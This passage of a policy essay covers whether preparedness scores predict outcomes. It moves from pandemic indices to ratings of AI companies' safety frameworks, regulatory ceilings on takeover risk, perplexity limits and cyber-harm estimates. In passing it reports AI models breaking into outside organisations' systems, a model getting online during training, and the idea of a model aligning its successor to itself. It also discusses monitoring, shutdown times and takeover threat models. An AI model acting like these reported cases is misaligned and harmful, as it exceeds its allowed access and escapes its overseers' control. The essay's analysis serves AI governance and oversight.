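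The real data moved in the same direction. Ledesma and colleagues found a weak correlation of +0.11 between the Index and excess death rates before adjusting for age, and −0.39 afterwards. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* separates the effect of correcting for missing deaths from that of adjusting for age, using data from 300 days after each country's first case and controlling for income. A 10 percent higher Index score was associated with 3 percent more reported deaths. After correcting for missing deaths, it was associated with 7 percent fewer deaths, and after also adjusting for age, 10 percent fewer. Only the last figure was distinguishable from no effect, and narrowly so.

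This is the best evidence for the Index, but it depends on whose estimates of excess deaths are right. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). When they repeated the analysis with estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, the association between the overall score and deaths disappeared. They point out that the WHO and *Economist* estimates rely more on reported deaths. But many countries have no complete death register, so IHME had to model part of the undercount from other information about each country. If that information is related to preparedness, some of the correlation could come from the model. According to the GHS Index website, the researchers included staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-produces the Index.

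Higher scores don't always go with better outcomes in IHME's estimates either. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) used the estimates for 177 countries to study separately how many people caught the virus and what share of infected people died. They adjusted for age and other things a government can't quickly change, such as altitude and income. Neither the Index nor the JEE was meaningfully associated with either outcome. Deaths depend on both, so two effects too small to detect separately might combine to produce the one that Ledesma and colleagues found.

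The most recent test suggests that the Index partly measures wealth. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But advanced economies averaged 58 points and emerging ones 47, and within each group the association was weaker and not statistically significant in most years. A comparison of rich and poor countries therefore can't prove that preparedness saved lives. Preparedness may still help among countries of similar wealth, since splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect.

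JEE scores did not predict COVID-19 outcomes any better. Lee and colleagues compared scores from 2016 to 2019 with reported COVID-19 figures up to July 2021 and found no association with the share of known cases that were fatal. Countries with higher scores reported more infections, which the researchers attribute to better testing. However, their summary figures include a country with more than three million COVID-19 deaths per million people, which is impossible. Some outcomes are probably mislabelled, so the result for infections deserves little weight.

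In *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022) compared 91 countries. After adjusting for age, access to health care and other factors, they found that each extra percentage point on the JEE was associated with about 3 percent fewer deaths from ordinary communicable diseases in 2019. Higher scores were associated with more reported COVID-19 deaths three months into the pandemic, and had no significant association with them after six or twelve months. Like BP's injury rate, the JEE was a better guide to common events than to a rare disaster. The researchers suggest that the JEE may be better suited to small outbreaks of known diseases, for which tests, treatments and routines already exist. A new virus required governments to expand all of these within weeks, and politicians made many of the decisions.

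### What a preparedness score is for

The Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021) concluded from the early results that the world needed a different kind of measure, because none of the existing rankings had predicted which countries would cope well. The Panel wanted assessments that better reflected how a system works under real stress, including where coordination and decision-making might break down.

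Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, replied that the scores were never meant as forecasts. The JEE helps a country find gaps and show donors where money would help. WHO uses compulsory self-assessments to hold governments to their duties under the International Health Regulations, the treaty on controlling the spread of disease. For these purposes, a score has to identify capacities that are necessary for a good response, even if they are not sufficient. For example, a government needs a laboratory that can identify a new virus, even though the laboratory is little use if the government ignores its results.

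They also doubt that the studies were a fair test. Besides the undercounting, a total at one date doesn't show which policies worked when, or which groups they protected. It also leaves out the damage the response did to the economy and to people's lives, which a good response should limit.

The defence is reasonable, but the scores can still be tested. Suppose that 100 of 200 countries have good laboratories, that success requires both good laboratories and competent leadership, and that half the countries with laboratories and half of those without have competent leadership. Then 50 of the countries with laboratories succeed, and none of the others do. The correlation between having laboratories and succeeding is 0.58. If only one country in ten has competent leadership, the correlation falls to 0.23. So a necessary capacity should still correlate with success in good data unless the other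 requirements are very rarely met. A more direct test is to look for countries that did well without the capacity. Finding several would be strong evidence that it was not necessary.

Both sides agree that the scores missed leadership and trust. The Index did include a question on trust, and the United States scored zero for public confidence in its government, but high marks on other questions outweighed that answer in the overall score. Ledesma and colleagues found that scores in the Index's risk environment category had a correlation of −0.59 with age-adjusted excess deaths, stronger than the correlation for the overall Index. It was also the only category in which higher scores still predicted fewer deaths when they used the WHO and *Economist* estimates of deaths. Among 57 high-income countries, the United States ranked 30th for risk environment and 41st for age-adjusted excess deaths,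 where 1st is best. Its states followed different strategies, and official rules delayed the use of new tests.

Bollyky and colleagues found that countries where people trusted the government, and especially one another, had fewer infections. If the relationship is causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country might have prevented 40 percent of infections worldwide. That assumption is quite uncertain, because countries with low trust also tend to have more inequality and corruption, either of which could help a virus spread.

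Stoto and colleagues see a practical reason to leave such things out of a score, since countries can't hold one another accountable for having good leaders. Leaving them out is fair to a health ministry, which can build a laboratory but can't choose a president. But a score used to forecast deaths has to include them, even if its users can't change them.

How governments use scores also matters for AI. A government could use a score to find out which AI companies have no plan for shutting down a dangerous model, and the score would be useful even if it predicted nothing. But if the government cites a rising average score as evidence that catastrophic risk is falling, it is using the score as a forecast and needs evidence that companies with higher scores have fewer or less serious failures. The published ratings of AI companies need the same evidence if they are used this way.

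### Exercises as a substitute for outcomes

When an outcome is common, an evaluator can test a score's predictive validity by checking it against that outcome. Hospitals that follow infection-control rules more closely should have fewer deaths after surgery, and if they don't, something is wrong with the rules or with how the hospitals measure compliance. Pandemics are too rare for regular tests like this. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* reports that the United States had spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002, with little systematic data for comparing programmes. Large emergencies were so uncommon that researchers could make only limited use of statistics to identify what predicts a good response.

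The obvious substitute is a realistic exercise. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* distinguishes tabletop exercises, in which people describe what they would do, from operational ones, in which they do it. A tabletop exercise is cheap and might reveal that two agencies each expect the other to order masks, but only an operational exercise would show that nobody has the key to the warehouse.

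There is little evidence that exercises predict performance better than the scores do. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* reports that there is too little research to know whether the methods of assessing exercises are effective. Ledesma and colleagues found no significant relationship between deaths and the Index's indicator for whether countries exercise their response plans. This is weak evidence against exercises, because the indicator does not measure how well a country performed in them. It measures only whether they took place, which is an output, like holding a training course.

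Exercises are also uncommon. The Independent Panel counted 33 in 2024, while nearly all of the 196 countries bound by the International Health Regulations filed the compulsory self-assessment. In its 2026 report, the panel called exercises too infrequent and too variable in quality to monitor countries reliably. Even in Europe, *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness* identified 21 pieces of public evidence about exercises and learning. Seven of these included a completed exercise, and one included a real event.

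The Panel wants countries to immediately fix the weaknesses that an exercise reveals. That makes sense for safety, but it complicates measurement. If a ministry rehearses the same imported case of Ebola every spring, its response times will improve even if it would not know how to respond to an influenza pandemic. An exercise meant as a test needs a scenario participants have not seen, for the same reason that a safeguard test needs new questions. Researchers could then check whether countries that do well in exercises also respond faster to real outbreaks.

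Ordinary outbreaks can also provide a direct measure of preparedness. The 7-1-7 target gives a country seven days to detect an outbreak after it begins, one day to notify the authorities and seven more to complete the first steps of its response. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* applied it to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. The countries met the detection target in 54 percent of events, the notification target in 71 percent and the response target in 49 percent. One event took 157 days to detect. According to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, WHO has since adopted the target in its work programme, and the Pandemic Fund includes it in its results framework.

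These times measure what people did, so a government can't improve them just by writing a plan. But they cover only outbreaks that somebody found, and a country could look faster by omitting the outbreaks it handled most slowly from the review. They also share a problem that Jain and colleagues identified in the JEE, because how quickly a country handles a cholera outbreak may be a poor predictor of how it would handle a new virus.

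AI developers could measure the same intervals when a model breaks into an outside system: how long the developer takes to notice, to warn the victim, and to fix the cause. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January 2026 break-in by one of its models, so it would have missed a seven-day detection target. A regulator that stages incidents to test developers' detection could also measure how long the staff on duty take to notice and stop the model. If these drills are a good measure of readiness, developers that do well in them should detect and contain real incidents faster.

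## Ratings of AI companies' safety policies

AI companies also get preparedness scores. Outside organisations grade companies' published safety policies and rank the companies by grade, but hardly anyone has checked whether companies with better grades handle dangerous models better.

These policies, often called frontier safety frameworks, set out which dangerous abilities in a model trigger which protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

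Companies began publishing frontier AI safety policies in September 2023. By December 2025, 20 companies had promised to adopt one and 12 had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### Two ways to grade a company

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all 12 policies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They scored each policy from 0 percent (not mentioned) to 100 percent (exemplary) on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They judged only the text of the policies, and gave "we will" a higher score than "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it.

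The criteria have different weights, but they form four groups that count equally: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 percent in the four groups, for an overall score of 34 percent, the highest of any company. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on much more than their safety policies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six domains, although not every expert graded every domain. They had 37 indicators to consider but could weight them as they liked. The institute averaged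 the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

The table shows the five companies that appear in both ratings.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues | Index, overall | Index, safety frameworks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C (2.01) | C |
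| xAI | 16% | F (0.65) | D |

The other four companies in the index are Chinese or European: Z.ai (0.88), Alibaba Cloud (0.87), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33). Among the other seven in the SaferAI study, G42 of the United Arab Emirates came third with 24 percent and Cohere came last with 8 percent. SaferAI discloses in the study that it helped write G42's policy.

The two ratings rank the companies in mostly the same order, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, so both ratings could share the same mistakes. They disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind largely because Meta made more explicit promises, while the index also counts research and testing.

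The index's overall score also depends on weighting its six domains equally. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. If existential safety made up half of the score, Anthropic would get about 2.05, a C, based on the published letter grades. A reader who cares mainly about catastrophic risk might prefer that weighting.

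### Key risk indicators

In these ratings, the criteria on key risk indicators come closest to assessing how a company measures risk. A key risk indicator is a measured quantity that triggers a response when it crosses a set threshold. Stelling and colleagues pair it with a key control indicator, which measures how well the protections work, to form an if-then rule.

Suppose a company adopts this rule for biological weapons: if novices with the model write workable laboratory plans at least twice as often as novices with only the internet, the company can't release the model until skilled testers need at least 100 hours to get past its safeguards. The comparison between novices is the risk indicator, and the testers' time is the control indicator.

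No company has published a rule this specific for misuse.

| What the raters looked for | Scores of the 12 companies |
|---|---|
| A risk threshold described in words | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did best, with 50% |
| A risk threshold with a number | Eight scored 10% or less |
| Monitoring of changes in risk outside the company | Google DeepMind 50%, Meta 25%, the other ten 0 to 10% |
| A numerical target for safeguards against misuse | None scored above 10% |
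| Reasons why meeting the thresholds keeps the risk acceptable | None scored above 50%; six scored 10% or less |
| A promise to stop development if protections fall short | Four scored 50%; eight scored 25% or less |

OpenAI has one of the few numerical thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking has no number. *Path to Astra* describes it as a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human guidance. In August 2026 OpenAI thought Astra might meet this threshold, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra did. Someone else could have looked at the same tests and decided that the systems were too few or too poorly protected to count.

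The low scores for monitoring outside changes matter because a model can become more dangerous without changing itself. In the earlier formula for expected attacks, a company's tests cover how much the model helps and the chance of getting past its safeguards, but not how many people attempt an attack. If a war or a new terrorist movement doubles that number, expected attacks double, but neither of the company's indicators changes.

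Stelling and colleagues check whether a policy contains a threshold, not whether it is set at a sensible level, so a policy with poor thresholds could score highly for key risk indicators. In the invented rule, a company could replace "twice as often" with "fifty times as often" and still earn the marks for having a number.

### Documents, practices and results

The SaferAI study bases its scores entirely on documents, so even the criteria about practices measure only what a company has written about them. NVIDIA, for example, earned 75 percent for its emergency procedures partly by promising regular safety drills, and it would have earned the same score even if it had never held one.

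The index is more varied. The table counts an indicator as a document if it depends mainly on what a company publishes, signs or declares, and as a practice if it depends mainly on what the company does. An indicator counts as a result if it covers the measured behaviour of the company's models or the record of harm.

| Domain | Documents | Practices | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1 | 5 | 0 |
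| Current harms | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential safety | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Information sharing | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17** | **15** | **5** |

If the experts weighted the indicators equally within each domain, documents would make up about 49 percent of the overall score, practices 41 percent and results 9 percent. Some indicators could reasonably go in another column, but moving two or three would still leave results with a small share.

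Four of the five results are scores on standard safety tests, which may partly measure general ability, as Ren and colleagues found. The fifth, the record of serious incidents and the company's response to them, would make up about 2 percent of the total.

The practice indicators can expose things that a policy leaves out. The Future of Life Institute reports that, for the models it assessed, no company had run controlled trials of how much the models help people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing was complete only after a period of broad use by its own staff. But the institute can't verify most of what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true, so the evidence for practices often consists of documents too.

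### Checking a rating against events

Researchers could test countries' preparedness scores against deaths from COVID-19, but nobody seems to have tested either rating of AI companies against incidents, independent safety tests or companies' records of keeping promises. Stelling and colleagues say only that closing the gap between companies could make AI much safer if better policies are associated with lower risk. They leave it to later research to compare the strength of companies' promises with their documented practices.

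In a crude comparison, companies with higher ratings have disclosed more incidents. The top four in the July 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all since disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems. These companies have very capable models and test them for hacking, and some searched their logs and published what they found, so the comparison doesn't show that good grades make companies dangerous. Countries with good laboratories similarly looked bad early in the pandemic because they detected more cases.

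A fair comparison would need more companies, and they would need to have similar models and to have searched equally hard for incidents. With only nine companies, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Independent tests of safeguards would be better evidence than incidents, but AISI's trends report does not name the companies whose models it compares.

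Promises are easier to check, because one policy contains dozens of them. A rater could list every promise with a deadline or a clear trigger and record a year later whether the company had kept it. The evidence so far is limited to individual cases. For example, Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a model card, which summarizes a model's abilities and test results, although xAI had promised in its policy to share such results.

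### Looking like a safe company

Governments that receive aid can also look better on paper than they are. In *Building State Capability* (2017), the development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock call this isomorphic mimicry, where an organisation copies the appearance of a working institution but doesn't function as one. The idea comes partly from biology, where a harmless snake's resemblance to a venomous one can protect it.

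In one of their examples, Uganda passed anti-corruption laws that scored close to perfect in an international rating, but the government enforced them poorly. Donors could easily read the laws, but it was much harder for them to find out whether prosecutors used them against powerful people. Mimicry doesn't require dishonesty, since the officials who draft such a law may sincerely hope it will work.

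An AI company can likewise publish thresholds, appoint a safety committee and sign pledges without changing which models it builds or releases. The best way to tell whether a policy affects those decisions is to look for times when the company followed it against its commercial interest, such as by delaying a release or cancelling a training run.

In July 2026, OpenAI had the best assessment of any company in the index's risk assessment domain. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Rating OpenAI's documents would not have revealed this.

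OpenAI then paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and put its largest training run on hold. It also made new monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed. These measures followed a public embarrassment, so OpenAI might have taken them without any framework. The delay to Astra is better evidence that the framework had an effect, because OpenAI paused work on the model after finding that it might cross the Critical threshold.

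Outsiders often can't see enough to settle such questions. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains, but its policy would get the same score whether or not the team exists.

An auditor with access to internal records could find out how many people work on these assessments, what they advised and how often the leadership overruled them. The auditor could also give staff a fake test result above a threshold, without warning, and see whether anyone stopped the release. G42 promises yearly outside audits of whether it follows its policy. In the version of its policy that SaferAI graded, Anthropic promised roughly yearly reviews of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether those procedures made its models safe.

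### Policies that change between ratings

A rating can become outdated in a few months because companies keep rewriting their policies. Anthropic's 34 percent rating is for the May 2025 version of its policy. The company replaced that version in February 2026 and by July was using *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The table shows three revisions that weakened a threshold or a promise.

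| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | The same, but compared with "historical rates" and without a number |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside experts will test the safeguards | xAI may give outside experts fuller versions of its publications |
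| Anthropic, February 2026 | A pause if it can't put adequate protections in place in time | No promise to pause on its own |

Google DeepMind's change could let the threshold rise as AI progress speeds up. Suppose research is already 1.8 times as fast as in 2020–2024. It would be close to the threshold in the old example, which was twice the 2020–2024 rate. But if the company now uses recent years as the historical rate and still looks for a doubling, research would have to reach 3.6 times the 2020–2024 rate.

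xAI's revision also removed some specific thresholds. Grok 4, released between the two versions, had already exceeded the earlier thresholds for hacking. This doesn't prove that xAI removed them for that reason, but it published no explanation that would let outsiders rule it out.

A company's grade can rise even after it weakens a commitment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic a C+ for its safety framework in December. In July 2026, after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause even if other companies did not, it got a B-. One expert on the July panel thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Others credited it for detailed thresholds and outside reviews of its risk reports. The index has no fixed weights, so panelists could count those strengths for more than the lost promise.

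Small changes in the overall score mean even less. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score went from 2.31 to 2.28. xAI's score fell much further, from 1.17 to 0.65, but the institute had added two indicators and an expert since December. xAI also did not return the survey this time, and returning it is one of the indicators.

OpenAI's rules have changed considerably since the July index. In August it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is acceptable.

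OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out protections for research, use by its own staff and public release. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has got online. It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Most policies lack a figure like the 35 seconds, which an outsider could test with a drill. It measures how long it takes to stop the model after someone gives the order. In August, OpenAI was aiming for its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. That target covers the time taken to notice a problem, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that OpenAI has become 50 times faster. If an alert takes 30 minutes, the model can still act for half an hour before anyone is alerted.

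Under SaferAI's method, OpenAI would get no credit for the 35 seconds unless it included them in its framework. Stelling and colleagues sensibly rate only the framework because it is a lasting commitment, whereas other documents may describe something a company did only once. But this means the rating can fail to reflect a real improvement or a broken promise.

### Why companies revise, and why raters want promises in writing

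Anthropic's main reason for its February revision was a collective action problem. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. If a less careful company took its place, the slowdown might not make anyone safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly warns that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

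The argument is reasonable for one company but becomes dangerous when every company uses it. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also have rules for measuring risk partly against what competitors' models can do or how competitors behave. If one company lowers its standards, the others can lower theirs without breaking any promise, which raises the risk for everyone.

Companies also have a good technical reason to avoid fixed promises. Nobody knew in 2023 what a dangerous model would look like in 2026, and keeping a bad threshold just to be consistent doesn't make a company safer. Aid projects that couldn't change their logframes had the same problem. Anthropic at least explained its revision at length, so outsiders could judge its reasons. Stelling and colleagues want every company to publish a log of changes with the reason for each.

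The raters defend grading documents by arguing that nobody can hold a company to a promise it never made. Outsiders noticed that Google DeepMind had dropped the figure "twice the 2020–2024 rate" only because the company had once published it. Comparing policies also makes it harder for a company to dismiss a promise as impractical, since another company may already have made it. However, companies outside the leading five had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and a company whose models can do little harm may find it easy to promise a lot.

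The law gives companies a reason to promise less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. A company that writes "we will pause" risks a fine it could avoid by writing "we may consider pausing." Stelling and colleagues reply that accountability means accepting this risk, but a slightly better grade gives companies little reason to accept it. Minimum requirements would reduce the advantage of vague wording. The EU's code of practice has some, requiring companies that sign it to submit frameworks that meet set criteria for risk management.

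## Estimating the risk itself and setting a ceiling on it

A safety policy can satisfy every rater without setting a limit on the risk of catastrophe. Some researchers want governments to impose such a limit. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described four ways the US government could slow development of the most capable models.

| Option | Example of a rule | What outsiders would check |
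|---|---|---|
| A pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | That none of it goes to training or research |
| Shares of computing power | At least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research with published results | How each company uses its chips |
| Delayed use in research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which models the researchers use |
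| A cap on risk | Each company creates less than 1 percent existential risk a month | The risk, as independent assessors estimate it |

Existential risk here means the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. The group calls the first three options imperfect proxies for lowering that risk. A fixed share of computing power, for example, adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when time is worth less than it would be later. And a company that catches a model trying to align its successor to itself needs to withdraw the model, but no rule about chips would require that. A cap on risk would reward anything that makes development safer, including a method that is ten times less efficient. But an auditor can't observe a 1 percent risk the way they can check what a company's chips are doing.

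The group derived the 1 percent figure from an estimate of how far regulation could reduce the risk, not from a view about how much risk is acceptable. It supposed that, at full speed, the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It also supposed that regulation could cut that chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. A 40 percent chance is a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Divided among three companies and 18 months, that is 0.0095, or about 1 percent per company per month. If regulation stretched the period to 30 months, the limit for the same 40 percent chance would be only about 0.6 percent per company per month.

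Three companies at the cap would together create about a 30 percent chance of catastrophe in a year. The AI Futures Project admits that this is enormous. By comparison, US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. But the group also thinks companies might find it extremely difficult to stay below 1 percent.

### A limit on how well models predict text

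OpenAI has suggested limiting AI capability instead. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits in November 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards before each increase in capability.

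Pachocki's yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that could come next. If p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better. Models actually predict fragments of words, so a fair comparison must account for how each model divides up the text. Perplexity costs little to measure and needs no human graders.

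In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models this way. It could also game the measure by training a model to do slightly worse on the test passages. Kaplan still published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate.

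Perplexity would be an imperfect proxy for danger even if nobody gamed it, because danger also depends on how well a company controls its models. Two models with the same perplexity would face the same limit even if only one of them had safeguards.

### How many halvings a ceiling requires

Gan has modelled how rules like these would affect the monthly hazard of catastrophe. In the model, a company divides its computing power between customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. The hazard is

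(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × exp(−S)

State hazard is the monthly danger of having a model of a given ability in the world. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each gain in ability, however long the gain takes. Each increase of 0.69 in S, the stock of safety knowledge, halves the hazard of the current model and all later ones.

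Slowing down can therefore increase the risk. A slower company passes through the same steps but spends more months at each level of ability, so state hazard has longer to accumulate. The delay lowers the overall risk only if it gives safety research enough time to outweigh this added hazard. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, a version of the rule on computing shares raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a version of the rule on delayed use raises it by 16.8 points. A regulator could therefore confirm that every company was obeying the rule even though the risk was rising.

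Pausing for a year at the start would lower the chance by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieved nothing. The company would have more chips when it resumed, so it would spend less time at the most dangerous levels. That benefit could disappear if rushing is disproportionately dangerous.

Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on the hazard and a deadline for development. Without any safety knowledge, the last and most capable model in the scenario has a state hazard of 2.82 a month, or about a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. Gan assumes that each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety research, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2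 months. Development can last 30 months, which is the 18 months it would take at full speed plus the 12 or so before a rival caught up with a halted leader.

That seems to leave plenty of time, but the answer depends on how productive safety research is.

| Productivity of safety research, compared with Gan's assumption | Minimum time to reach the ceiling |
|---|---|
| 100% | 17 months |
| 69% | 25 months |
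| 57% | 30 months |
| 50% | 34 months |
| 25% | 69 months |

Below 57 percent, no rule can keep both promises, and even at 57 percent, companies would have no computing power left to develop the model. Gan found a plan that works at 69 percent or above. Companies do only safety research for a year, then start the development schedule they would otherwise have followed, using all their spare computing power for more safety research. Customers get nothing for the whole 30 months. At 69 percent, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe.

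Gan describes the scenario's numbers as judgements, not estimates. The 2.9 months per halving, for example, largely restates the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would have that effect. AISI could report that one model took an expert 42 times as long to jailbreak as another, but nobody knows how many halvings of the hazard that corresponds to.

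The 75 percent is just as uncertain. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and that AI researchers in surveys gave median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for the chance that AI turns out very badly. If the chance at full speed were 5 percent and the ceiling stayed the same, the last model's state hazard would be only about twice the ceiling. One halving would then be nearly enough, and companies could achieve it in a little over three months. The same ceiling could therefore be nearly impossible or fairly easy to meet, depending on which forecast is right.

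A monthly ceiling is also a weak limit on total risk. Companies that stayed exactly at Gan's ceiling for 30 months would create a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. A cumulative hazard budget would limit the total directly, but a regulator would have just as much trouble measuring how much of the budget a company had used.

### Putting a price on attacks

Estimates of misuse can at least start from crimes that people already commit. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to convert companies' thresholds for hacking into a common unit. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's describes what a model can do, so the same model could cross one and not the other. The common unit is expected harm per year:

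harm from AI = extra attacks × chance of success × harm per success

The researchers calculated this for ten kinds of attack and added up the results. The table shows three of them, for a publicly available model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026).

| Kind of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Chance that an extra attempt succeeds | Harm per success | Expected harm a year |
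|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing logins with fake messages | 80 million | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Compromising systems on a national scale | 12 | 0.24 | 0.1% | $10 billion | $2.4 million |

The total for all ten is $67.9 billion. The inputs are the researchers' own illustrative assumptions. They chose the attack numbers so that harm without AI would total $500 billion a year, a published estimate of global cybercrime losses with an uncertainty range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 60 percent comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. When the researchers instead multiplied the chances of success at each stage of an attack, they got 8.4 percent for the same quantity. They note the sevenfold difference but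 do not resolve it.

The total is a poor measure of catastrophic risk. Nearly three-quarters of it comes from common crimes such as fake messages and simple malware. The total would rise by less than half a percent if the chance of success in the last row rose a hundredfold, from 0.1 to 10 percent, but it would fall by almost 3 percent if better spam filters stopped a tenth of the extra login thefts. Someone watching the total could conclude that AI had become safer in a year when attacks on a whole country became far more likely to succeed. Catastrophic attacks therefore need a separate total, just as they need a separate series of incidents.

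The calculation is more useful for showing what a company would have to prove. To bring the expected harm below $1 billion a year, the company would have to cut attackers' access to about 1.5 percent of what a public release gives them. Under the researchers' assumptions, the harm would be $0.32 billion if only vetted customers could use the model. But that figure depends on how many criminals get through the vetting, which an auditor would have to measure.

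Anterola and colleagues would require extra safeguards once a model completes the whole simulated attack with a fixed amount of computing power, regardless of the dollar figures. They give no estimate of harm for biological weapons because no validated test covers every stage from planning an attack to carrying it out.

### Lives saved in a model

Aid organisations report similar calculations as results. The Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, estimated that programmes it supported had saved 8.7 million lives by the middle of 2012. Nobody can count the people who would have died without treatment, so such totals come from models that combine the number of people a programme reached with an assumed effect. In *Methodological and Policy Limitations of Quantifying the Saving of Lives* (2013), McCoy and colleagues questioned the assumptions behind the Fund's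 estimate and how much of the credit belonged to the Fund.

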